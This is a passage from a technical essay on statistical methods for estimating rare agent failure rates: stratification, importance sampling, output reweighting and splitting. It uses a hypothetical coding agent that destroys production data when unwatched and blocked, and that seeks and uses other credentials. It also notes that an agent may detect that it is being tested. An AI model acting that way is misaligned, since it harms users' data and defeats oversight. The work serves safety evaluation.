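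Survey statisticians also merge neighbouring strata when samples are small, as *Endogenous post-stratification in surveys* (2008) mentions. This can badly bias the estimate if the tester sampled the strata at different rates. Merging strata 2 and 3 would give 103 events in 800 runs, a failure rate of 12.9%. Multiplying that rate by their joint share of 5.1% gives 0.66%, more than nine times the correct estimate. The merged rate is wrong for the same reason as the raw test rate, because blocked tasks make up most of the merged stratum's runs but only a fiftieth of its natural sessions.

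### Strata assigned after the runs

A tester may also sort runs into strata after finishing them, which statisticians call post-stratification. The estimate uses the same formula. The number of runs in each stratum is now random, but given those counts, the same variance formula applies. *Stratified Permutational Berry--Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025) states this equivalence for surveys.

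Post-stratification can correct an accidental imbalance. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different writing styles, but some of the rewrites failed, which could have changed the mix of easy and hard questions. The paper therefore sorted the prompts into ten levels of difficulty and weighted the results to match the original mix. An agent tester could do the same if simulated environments crash more often in some strata than in others.

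Reweighting cannot make up for missing runs. A plain random sample of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of including none from stratum 3. The tester would then have no estimate of that stratum's failure rate, whatever its natural share.

The sorting rule must also depend only on the scenario, not on what the agent did. Suppose the company creates a stratum for sessions in which the agent ran a delete command, and uses an older agent's logs to set the stratum's share at 1%. If the new agent runs delete commands in 5% of sessions, that stratum will contribute only a fifth of what it should to the estimate.

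Testers can legitimately use the agent's actions to choose which transcripts people grade, because they can count how many of the new agent's own runs fall in each group. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the researchers aimed to review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, for each benchmark. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide confidence intervals. The unflagged transcripts pose the same problem as routine work, because if these transcripts are the large majority, a few missed violations among them could matter a great deal.

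### Natural shares from a sample of logs

The natural shares usually come from a sample of logs, so they have sampling error too. With m logged sessions drawn at random, this adds approximately

Σ W_h (f_h − μ)² / m

to the variance. For the company, a sample of 10,000 sessions would raise the standard error from 0.029 to 0.030 percentage points. Only about ten of those sessions would fall in stratum 3, so its share would be uncertain by about a third, but the stratum contributes too little for this to matter much. A company that wants only the overall rate can therefore manage with far fewer than the 100,000 sessions it would take to measure that share to within a tenth. A sample of 1,000 would be too small. The standard error would rise to 0.036 points, and there would again be a 37% chance of missing stratum 3 altogether.

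### Two studies of agent skills

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads to gain a new ability. Their weighted rates describe software artefacts, not agent actions, so they are not agent failure rates, but the studies show how much weighting can change a result and where it can go wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and flagged 26.1% as having at least one vulnerability. To look more closely at different categories, they used a sample of 1,218 skills and deliberately oversampled those with executable scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of all skills. The raw vulnerability rate in the sample was 38.7%. Weighting lowered it to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% in the full scan.

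The researchers weighted skills by marketplace and by whether they had scripts. The larger marketplace had 64.4% of all skills but only half the sample, so its skills got a weight of 1.29. Skills with scripts got a weight of 0.29, and those from the larger marketplace got the product of the two, 0.37. Multiplying the weights is correct if marketplace and scripts are independent, both among all skills and in the sample. If they were independent in the sample, but nine-tenths of all skills with scripts came from the larger marketplace, the correct weight for skills with scripts would be 0.52 instead of 0.37 in the larger marketplace, and 0.06 instead of 0.21 in the smaller one. The full scan covered every skill, so the researchers could have counted the skills in each of the four combinations and avoided assuming independence.

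The sample also appears to have been unrepresentative within its strata. In the full scan, 40.6% of skills with scripts had a vulnerability, compared with 24.2% of the others. At those rates, a sample with 40% scripted skills should have a raw rate of about 31%, not 38.7%. Liu and colleagues also oversampled rare types of vulnerability, and their weights don't correct for this. Ignoring the marketplace weights, the drop from 38.7% to 27.3% after weighting implies that about 63% of the sampled skills with scripts were vulnerable, far more than in the full scan. The weighted rate was close to the full scan's partly because skills with scripts make up so little of the total.

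Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for pairs of skills that are harmless separately but risky together, such as one that reads files and another that sends data over the internet. Their scanner checked 211,575 pairs against ten risky patterns and flagged 22.25% of them. An auditor who could see two language models' verdicts then checked 20 matches for each pattern. The researchers weighted each pattern's result by its share of all matches and estimated that 18.2% of matches were genuine, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. As in the company's test, a few cases strongly affect the estimate. The most common pattern accounts for 42.7% of matches, and the auditor judged two of its 20 sampled matches genuine. If the auditor had judged a third genuine, the overall estimate would have risen by about two percentage points.

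Turning this into a rate for pairs took a further assumption, because one pair can match several patterns and the strata therefore overlap. The estimated share of risky pairs is about 4% if each pair's matches are either all genuine or all false, and 6.8% if every genuine match belongs to a different pair. Wang and colleagues note that the true rate could be below 4%, since genuine matches may cluster in pairs that fit several patterns. They could have avoided the problem by sorting pairs into strata that don't overlap, for example by the full set of patterns each pair matches.

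Even an exact count of risky pairs would not show how often agents misuse them. When asked to download and run a script, six models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, but in only 11 of 18 with a risky pair installed.

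## Reweighting by likelihood ratios

Stratification works well when a test has a few scenario classes and many runs in each. It is much less practical when a program generates every scenario from many settings. Twenty yes/no settings give more than a million combinations, so almost every stratum would be empty. Other settings, such as the age of a backup, are continuous and don't fall into classes. The tester can instead weight each run by w(x) = p(x) / q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the run's settings in deployment and in the test.

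### A generator with three settings

Suppose the company replaces its three strata with a generator that can turn three features on or off. In real use, each feature has the frequency shown below. In the test, the generator turns each feature on half the time, independently of the others.

| Feature | Natural frequency | Test frequency | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
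| Nobody is watching the session | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| The task is blocked | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| The agent has write access to production data | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 1.9 |

(The 5% is the combined share of strata 2 and 3, rounded from 5.1%.)

If the features are also independent in real use, a run's weight is the product of its three factors. A run with all three features gets 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.0008. A run with none of them gets 1.8 × 1.96 × 1.9, or about 6.7. Runs with no features make up an eighth of the test on average but account for 84% of the total weight, because 84% of real sessions have none of the features.

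Suppose the agent's failure rates are the same as before: 1% with write access alone, 20% with write access and a blocked task, and zero otherwise. In 1,000 runs the company should expect about 52 failures, a raw test rate of 5.25%. The weighted rate is 0.069%, which matches the stratified estimate apart from rounding.

### The ordinary and self-normalised estimators

There are two ways to average weighted runs. Let y_i be 1 if the event happened in run i and 0 if it didn't.

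ordinary estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) y_i

self-normalised estimate = Σ w(x_i) y_i / Σ w(x_i)

The first divides by the number of runs, and the second divides by the sum of the weights. The weights average 1 over the test distribution, so the two denominators are about equal in a large test.

The ordinary estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would be exactly μ. Its variance is

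(1/n) [Σ q(x) w(x)² f(x) − μ²]

The lecture notes *Advanced Simulation Methods* give a sufficient condition for this variance to be finite. For a yes/no event, the condition is that the weights have an upper limit. Owen warns that importance sampling can have infinite variance without one.

The self-normalised estimator is a ratio of two random quantities, which makes it slightly biased. The slides *Importance Sampling* note that the bias vanishes as the test grows and derive it by the delta method, a standard approximation for functions of averages. For a yes/no event it gives

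bias ≈ (1/n) Σ q(x) w(x)² [μ − f(x)]

variance ≈ (1/n) Σ q(x) w(x)² [f(x)(1 − μ)² + (1 − f(x)) μ²]

For the company's 1,000 runs, both estimates have standard errors of about 0.04 percentage points, and the bias of the self-normalised estimate is about half a percent of the estimate. The choice between them hardly matters here because the event is rare, so nearly all runs contribute zero to the numerator, whatever their weight.

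The choice matters a great deal for common outcomes. Suppose the company uses the same runs to estimate the share of sessions in which the agent destroys nothing. The ordinary estimate of that share has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, and it comes out at about 106% if the test happens to include 135 runs with no features instead of the expected 125. The self-normalised estimate cannot exceed 100%, and its standard error is still 0.04 points, because a chance surplus of heavily weighted runs raises both the numerator and the denominator.

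The self-normalised estimator also works when the tester knows the weights only up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels. But the test must include every kind of natural scenario, including the safe ones. Suppose the company ran only stratum 3 scenarios, which all have the weight 0.001, and the agent failed in 20% of them. The ordinary estimate would be 0.02%, which is stratum 3's correct contribution to the overall failure rate. The self-normalised estimate would be 20%, since equal weights cancel.

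The ordinary estimator is therefore better when the tester knows p and q exactly and has filled the test with dangerous scenarios. If the scenario alone determines the outcome, the ordinary estimator's error can in principle shrink to zero, while the self-normalised estimator's relative standard error for a rare event is at least about 2/√n, or 6% with 1,000 runs. The self-normalised estimator is better for common outcomes and when the weights are approximate.

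Stratification is the special case in which the weight is constant within each stratum. In the company's original test, the three weights were 4.745, 0.167 and 0.002. The weights of the 1,000 runs sum to exactly 1,000 because the company fixed the number of runs in each stratum, so both estimators give the same result, 0.07%.

### Features that occur together

The weight of 0.0008 depends on the three features being independent in real use, which would make them occur together in 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01% of sessions. But suppose that all the company's blocked production work happens in overnight maintenance jobs that nobody watches. Every session in stratum 3 then has all three features, so the true frequency is 0.1%. The correct weight is 0.001 / 0.125 = 0.008, so 0.0008 is ten times too small.

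How much this changes the estimate depends on where the agent fails. Suppose it destroys data in 20% of blocked production sessions when nobody is watching, and that someone always stops it when it is watched. In 125 runs with all three features, the company should see about 25 events. These events add 0.02% to the estimate with the correct weight and 0.002% with the multiplied weight. Using the multiplied weight therefore lowers the total from about 0.07% to 0.05%, even though the company measured each feature's natural frequency correctly.

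Checking that the weights average 1 would not reveal the mistake, because the multiplied frequencies still form a valid distribution, just not that of the company's sessions. The company has to count how often each combination occurs in its logs. It can easily do this for eight combinations but cannot for a million, so with many features the tester should look for the ones that depend on each other and estimate those jointly. For the maintenance jobs, the company could multiply the frequency of write access by the frequency of a block given write access, and then by the frequency of nobody watching given both.

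### Estimating the weight with a classifier

If the tester has a sample of natural scenarios but no formula for p(x), a classifier can estimate the ratio directly. The tester mixes N_p logged sessions with N_q test scenarios and trains the classifier to tell them apart. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that scenario x came from the logs. For a well-calibrated classifier, the odds c(x) / (1 − c(x)) equal the expected number of natural copies of x in the mixture divided by the expected number of test copies, which is N_p p(x) / (N_q q(x)). Rearranging gives

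w(x) = (N_q / N_p) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

The first factor corrects for the sample sizes. With 9,000 logged sessions and 1,000 test scenarios, a scenario equally common in both distributions has c = 0.9 and odds of 9. Multiplying by 1,000/9,000 gives the correct weight of 1.

A classifier can also learn which features occur together. If all three of the company's features occur in 0.1% of real sessions, the mixture contains about nine such sessions from the logs and 125 from the test. That gives c = 0.067 and a weight of 0.008 without assuming independence, although the estimate depends on only about nine logged sessions.

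The method fails when the classifier can easily tell the two kinds of scenario apart, so high classifier accuracy is a bad sign for the estimate. Suppose every test scenario mentions the same fictional company, which never appears in the logs. A good classifier will give every test scenario a value of c close to zero. Changing that value from 0.001 to 0.0001 makes almost no difference to the classifier's accuracy but shrinks the weight tenfold. Normalising the weights makes the problem harder to notice, because it scales them back up and produces a plausible rate that depends mostly on classifier noise.

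The tester can leave the fictional name out of the classifier's inputs and include only features that plausibly affect the agent. Like strata, the weights then correct only the mix of those features, so the estimate may still be wrong if the agent can infer from the name that it is in a test.

### Lane changes weighted back to real traffic

Researchers on self-driving cars turned likelihood ratios into a practical testing method. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) estimated how often an automated car would run into a slower car that cuts in front of it. Instrumented cars had recorded 403,581 lane changes in ordinary traffic during a Michigan road study, and the researchers used the roughly 174,000 in which the gap between the cars was closing.

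They described each lane change by three numbers: the other car's speed, the gap between the cars, and the time to collision if neither changed speed. They then fitted distributions to these numbers to get p(x). In the recordings, the gap had little effect on the time to collision at a given speed, so they could multiply the two probabilities.

The car under test was a computer model with cruise control and automatic emergency braking. To find a good q(x), the researchers simulated batches of 100 or 500 lane changes, identified which ones led to the event, shifted the test distribution towards those, and repeated. For conflicts, in which the test car came too close to the other car, the search mainly shortened the gaps. For crashes, it mainly shortened the time to collision, the quantity that triggers emergency braking.

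This q(x) could have given unlimited weights, because the natural distribution has more extremely short gaps than q(x) does, and the ratio between the two grows without limit as the gap shrinks. The researchers avoided this by excluding gaps under 10 centimetres.

The reweighted conflict rate agreed with the rate from plain simulation. The researchers then compared how many miles each method needed to estimate a rate to within 20% with 80% confidence.

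| Event | Miles of natural driving | Miles in the skewed test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of this reduction. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes 16-fold, from 5,900 to 364. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes, an average of 7.6 miles. An agent tester could get a similar reduction by starting each run just before the obstacle appears, but would need to know how many such obstacles an average session contains.

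### Scenarios that unfold over many steps

A lane change takes only one draw, since the researchers assumed that the other car's speed stayed constant afterwards. Most driving goes on for longer, as does most agent work, and what happens next depends on what the system under test has just done. The scenario then includes what the surroundings do before each action, and its weight is a product over steps:

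w = Π p(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Here u_k is what the surroundings do at step k, and s_k is the situation at that point. The agent's own choices don't appear, because the same agent acts in the test and in use, so its probabilities cancel. (Making the agent itself choose differently is a separate technique.)

Suppose a command naturally fails 10% of the time, but the test environment makes it fail 50% of the time at two points in a session. A run in which it fails twice has a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The weight is 0.36 with one failure and 3.24 with none.

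Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, applied likelihood-ratio reweighting to one car following another. At every step, the test drew a new acceleration for the lead car, with the average shifted to make the driving more dangerous. This cut the length of the test by a factor of 300 to 100,000. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, used a program that learned how to skew each step while the test ran. In a small grid world where an agent failed about four times in 1,000 episodes, their method needed 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

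Multiplying many ratios makes the weights very uneven. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by leaving most of the traffic alone. At each step, their program scores every manoeuvre open to each nearby car. The score, called criticality, is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. If no car has a positive score, every car behaves naturally. Otherwise the program skews only the car with the highest total, drawing its manoeuvre from

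q(u | s) = ε p(u | s) + (1 − ε) × (criticality of u / total criticality of that car)

All other draws have a ratio of 1, so they don't change the weight. Including the natural component at each step is a stepwise version of Hesterberg's defensive mixture. With ε = 0.5, no single ratio can exceed 2, but the product of ten ratios could still reach 1,024.

In practice, each test had few ratios to multiply. The program adjusted about 1.5% of nearby manoeuvres, or roughly six per mile, and each test covered only 400 metres, so the program averaged fewer than two adjustments per test.

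The researchers tried the method on two simulated cars. The first needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer, and the second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. The second car crashed in 4.6% of the skewed tests, but its natural rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about one in six million tests. The unweighted rate was therefore nearly 300,000 times too high. The weighted rates of all five types of crash agreed with plain simulation to within the precision of the test.

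### When the stand-in is too careful

Feng and colleagues used a simple driver model in place of the car under test to estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built a test around an overcautious driver model and used it on a less cautious car. With this mismatch, the estimate did not reach the car's true crash rate, probably because the test seldom included situations that the driver model would have handled safely but the car would not.

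Basing the test on three stand-ins with different driving styles solved the problem for all three cars tested. This mixture needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than natural simulation, and 43 to 46 times fewer when it was tuned to each car. The scenarios had more than 1,400 variables, but the weights depended only on the few whose distributions the test changed.

A tester can also improve the estimate after the runs are finished. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) sorted finished tests into strata by how many critical moments each contained. Within each stratum, they used regression to remove some of the variation that came from the choice of test distribution. This reduced the number of tests needed by about another factor of ten.

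### Driving tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies the method to whole trips and complete driving software. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that combines a natural environment with a skewed one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes an assessment that still skews one car at a time.

In the 2026 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues put more effort into modeling the natural distribution. They make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, since real crashes often begin with such errors, and adjust how often each error occurs until the simulated mix of crash types resembles the real one.

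*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in this environment. Human drivers in the simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records. The match is reassuring but not a fully independent check, because the researchers had tuned the simulation with crash data. From about 3,500 simulated laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

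A crash rate that high is also fairly easy to measure without weights. About 33,000 miles of plain simulation would produce 100 crashes, while a car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles. The result shows that the method can handle a complete driving system, but it is a weaker test of rare-event estimation than the 2021 experiments.

The same study included a separate test of 14 driving skills, in which the researchers deliberately ignored how often situations naturally occur. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware had a collision in 79% of runs. The researchers used these results to decide whether Autoware had passed each skill, not to estimate a crash rate.

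Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so their estimate leaves out crashes that begin with a perception error. They also say that simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods is still difficult. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds biases in the behaviour, motion and distribution of scenarios in existing crash simulations, and uses records of real crashes to guide new ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) argues that existing importance sampling does not scale to long sequences of decisions with many possible states, and proposes a method that adapts the test distribution to the current state.

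### What recorded driving offers that agent tasks lack

Driving researchers can count how often drivers choose each manoeuvre in a given situation. Feng and colleagues gave each car 33 options every second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. They described the situation by a few speeds and distances, so the same situation recurred often enough in the recordings for them to count drivers' choices.

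A coding agent's session includes a free-text task, a directory of files and a history of messages. Hardly any session occurs twice, so counting can't be used to estimate its natural frequency. A language model can assign a probability to any text, but that probability is not the frequency with which customers write it. Reducing each session to a few features makes counting possible, but nobody knows in advance which features are enough. For example, a harmless-looking comment in a file may matter more than the type of task.

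Danger on the road is also easy to estimate from drivers' speeds and distances, because a short gap that is closing fast is risky for almost any car. Agent testers have no equally dependable measure. Driving researchers can compare their simulated traffic with public crash records, but companies rarely publish how many agent sessions ended without harm.

An agent tester can still borrow the idea of skewing very little. The company could draw real sessions at random, keep their text and files, and change only whether the task is blocked. The unknown probability of the text is then the same in p(x) and q(x) and cancels, leaving

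w = p(blocked or not | session) / q(blocked or not | session)

If 2% of comparable deployment sessions meet a block and the test blocks 50% of its runs, a blocked run gets a weight of 0.04 (2%/50%) and any other run gets 1.96 (98%/50%), no matter how unusual the run's text is. The company still has to estimate the real block rate for each kind of session, and its artificial blocks have to affect the agent as real ones would.

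## Events that stay rare inside the chosen scenarios

A failure can be rare because the situation that provokes it is rare, or because the agent seldom fails even in that situation. The company's test contains both cases. Blocked tasks with production access are rare, but the agent fails in 20% of them. The company guessed a failure rate of only 0.01% for routine work, which is common.

Scenario weights solve the problem of rare situations, since the company can run as many blocked tasks as it likes and reduce their weight afterwards. They don't help with behaviour that is rare within a scenario. At a failure rate of 0.01%, 200 routine runs contain 0.02 failures on average, so the test will probably record none, and reweighting can't produce a useful estimate from zero failures.

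Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a case in which the rarity comes entirely from the scenario. Their small language models always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so f(x) was either 0 or 1. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They oversampled inputs that pushed the model towards the target, then reweighted the results. With about 65,000 model calls, this gave better estimates than plain sampling, which would almost never have produced the target.

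Those probabilities refer to the artificial distributions, not to deployment. Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that the behaviours people actually worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. An agent's f(x) can also be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

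The direct way to estimate f(x) is to run the same scenario r times and divide the number of events by r. The standard error is √(f(1 − f)/r). For a scenario with a 20% failure rate, that is 13 percentage points after 10 runs and 4 points after 100. The result applies only to that scenario, and estimating a deployment rate requires many scenarios.

With a fixed number of runs, a tester has to choose between more scenarios and more runs of each. For m randomly drawn scenarios with r runs each, the variance of the average is

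B/m + V/(mr)

Here B is the variance of f(x) across scenarios, and V is the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)), the variance due to the agent's randomness. Extra runs of the same scenarios reduce only the second term.

Suppose the agent fails 40% of the time in half of all blocked tasks and never in the other half. The average is still 20%, with B = 0.04 and V = 0.12. The company could divide its 500 runs of stratum 3 in several ways:

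| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the 20% | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.2 points | 154 |
| 5 | 100 | 9.1 points | 19 |

One run per scenario is best if new scenarios take no effort to set up. If setting up a scenario takes as much effort as c runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(c × V/B). With c = 12, the company should run each blocked task six times.

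The runs of one scenario form a cluster. They share a task, files and obstacles, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A tester who treated the 500 runs in the second row as independent would report a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 3.2. Averaging the runs of each scenario first, then calculating the standard error from the spread of the 50 averages, corrects this. If several scenarios come from the same customer's files, all of that customer's runs form one cluster.

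Clustering matters less if f(x) is similar across scenarios, but in language models f(x) can vary by orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million probability of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 innocent rewordings of that request, the one most likely to get a harmful answer had a probability of 19%. Thousands of runs of the original wording would have revealed almost nothing about the risk from that kind of request.

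### Reweighting the agent's outputs

Importance sampling also works on outputs. The tester draws runs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and gives each output o the weight

v(o) = (original model's probability of o) / (altered model's probability of o)

Both probabilities are for the same scenario. Suppose the original model destroys data in 0.01% of routine sessions and the altered model does so in 10%, and that the alteration makes every way of failing more likely by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 runs of the altered model, the company should expect 50 failures, which would give an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%, the original model's rate.

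In practice, the altered model will favour some ways of failing over others. Yang and colleagues, who call their method Iterative Unalignment, separate the two effects on precision. If the altered model fails with probability r, the squared relative standard error from N runs is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how unevenly the altered model has amplified the different ways of failing, and it is zero if the model has amplified them all equally. With r = 10%, D = 0 and 500 runs, the relative standard error is 13%. For an event with a probability of 0.01%, plain sampling with the same number of runs would give a relative standard error of 447%.

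Now suppose the original model has two equally likely ways to destroy data, but 99% of the altered model's failures are of one kind. D rises to about 24 and the relative standard error to 71%. There is also a 61% chance that none of the 500 runs includes the other kind of failure. In that case, the estimate would be about half the true rate, and the weights would look normal.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested output reweighting on 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Phi-4. The researchers first sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely answer, each complied with 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 samples, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of requests and Qwen with 63.9%. Many requests therefore had a small chance of a harmful answer that a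 single try would miss.

The researchers created the altered model by shifting the original model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They kept the two models similar enough for the weights to stay moderate. The reweighted estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

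The comparison with plain sampling becomes weak for events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 plain samples contain only one such event on average. The researchers also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Their method produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, and nothing in the study could confirm estimates that low.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, choosing events whose true probability they could calculate separately. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". In 50-token outputs from the small model GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain sampling, to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten 95% of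 the time.

However, each event needed its own altered model, and training one took another 38,400 samples. Even so, the method used roughly 950 times less computing than plain sampling for these events. For a much more common event, with a probability of 0.26%, training made the method use about 60 times more computing than plain sampling.

In both studies, each probability is an estimate of how often the model would fail on one exact prompt, and it doesn't account for how often users send that prompt.

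### Using both weights on long agent runs

If a tester draws scenarios from a test distribution and outputs from an altered model, each run's weight is the scenario weight times the output weight, w(x) × v(o). Averaging this weight over all runs, with runs where the event doesn't occur counted as zero, estimates the event's deployment rate, provided that w(x) comes from real use.

In the company's test, a routine run has a scenario weight of 4.745. If the company had used the altered model for its 200 routine runs, it should have seen about 20 failures instead of 0.02. Each failure would have a total weight of 4.745 × 0.001 = 0.0047. Dividing their combined weight by the 1,000 runs in the test gives 0.0095 percentage points, which is 94.9% of 0.01%. Adding this would raise the estimated deployment rate from 0.07% to about 0.08%.

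This is much harder for a real coding agent, because v(o) is the product of one ratio per token the agent writes. Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% per token, independently from one token to the next. After 50 tokens, a typical weight is above or below the median by a factor of two. After 10,000 tokens, which a coding session can easily reach, the factor is about 22,000, and a few runs will dominate the estimate.

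The tester can reduce this problem by using the altered model for only part of the run. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the altered model writes the beginning of an answer and the original model writes the rest, so all later ratios are 1. An agent tester could perhaps switch to the altered model only when a command fails, much as driving researchers skew only a few manoeuvres. This would not help with failures that build up gradually over many steps.

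The tester also needs the exact probability of every token under both models, including any hidden reasoning. Outside testers who use a model through a company's interface often cannot get these probabilities. The tester does not need the probabilities of tool responses if those responses depend only on what has happened so far, because they are then the same for both models and cancel.

*Estimating Tail Risks* gives a formula for conversations with several turns, but its experiments cover only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. The outputs in Yang and colleagues' study were at most 50 tokens long. Neither study shows that output reweighting works for an agent using tools.

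### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods break a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened, and multiply the conditional probabilities. They do not require an altered model.

RareTrap, the prompt generator of Eshra and colleagues, uses a version called subset simulation. In one experiment, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort. The program proceeded as follows:

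1. It sent 1,000 random prompts and found the length that the longest tenth of responses reached, which was 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those responses, it made small random changes to the numbers that generate a prompt. It accepted a change only if the new response was still at least 878 tokens long. This took 900 more evaluations and produced a sample of prompts with long responses.
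3. It found the length that the longest tenth of this new sample reached, 1,719 tokens, and repeated the process. The next threshold was 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last sample, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%, from 3,700 evaluations. The same number of plain samples would have contained about one such response. Eshra and colleagues also report results from as few as 200 evaluations, but only for events that occur at least 10% of the time, for which plain sampling is enough.

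The method needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling in the four cases where the researchers compared the two, but the researchers did not check the method on much rarer events.

The estimates apply to an artificial prompt distribution. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts that the generator sent to Sonnet. Replacing the language model that supplies the generator's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

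*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the same kind of task as Wu and Hilton, again with artificial prompts. For the rarest tokens, a search through inputs often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore search through the model's internal activations, using a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. This gives fewer zero estimates, but the estimate is biased if the fitted distribution is wrong.

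Splitting is easy with response length because the length so far measures how close a run came to the event. Data destruction either happens or doesn't, so the company would have to define the intermediate stages itself. Suppose that in routine work the agent looks for another credential in 5% of sessions, goes on to use one in 10% of those, and destroys data in 2% of the sessions where it uses one. Multiplying the three rates gives data destruction in 0.01% of routine sessions.

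The company could run 1,000 sessions and save the state of the 50 or so in which the agent starts looking. It could restart each of these 20 times, save the 100 or so runs in which the agent uses a credential, and restart each of those 10 times. It should then see about 20 cases of destruction, while plain sampling would need 200,000 sessions to find as many. Restarts from the same saved session are not independent, so the analysis should treat them as a cluster. The company would also need to count separately any destruction that skips a stage. If it draws the first 1,000 sessions at random from its routine work, the estimate applies to deployment.

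Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a similar method while a model writes its answer to one fixed prompt. Their program generates many responses in parallel, with weights that sum to 1, and pauses at regular intervals to sort the unfinished responses into groups. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, but keeps each group's total weight the same. If a group with a weight of 0.02 grows from two responses to ten, each of the ten gets 0.002. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the responses in which the event occurs.

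This estimate is unbiased however the program groups the responses, but its precision depends on the grouping. In the main experiment, a small model continued a children's story, and the event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activity early on and a toxicity score later, and it was as precise as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. Grouping by toxicity score alone was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many, so both were worse than plain sampling.

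Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability. The gain is much smaller than those reported for output reweighting, but Weighted Ensemble has an advantage if the grading rule changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, two methods that steered towards the original event underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while Weighted Ensemble was off by 1% to 14%. A company would face the same problem if it later decided to count overwritten files as destroyed data.

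### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

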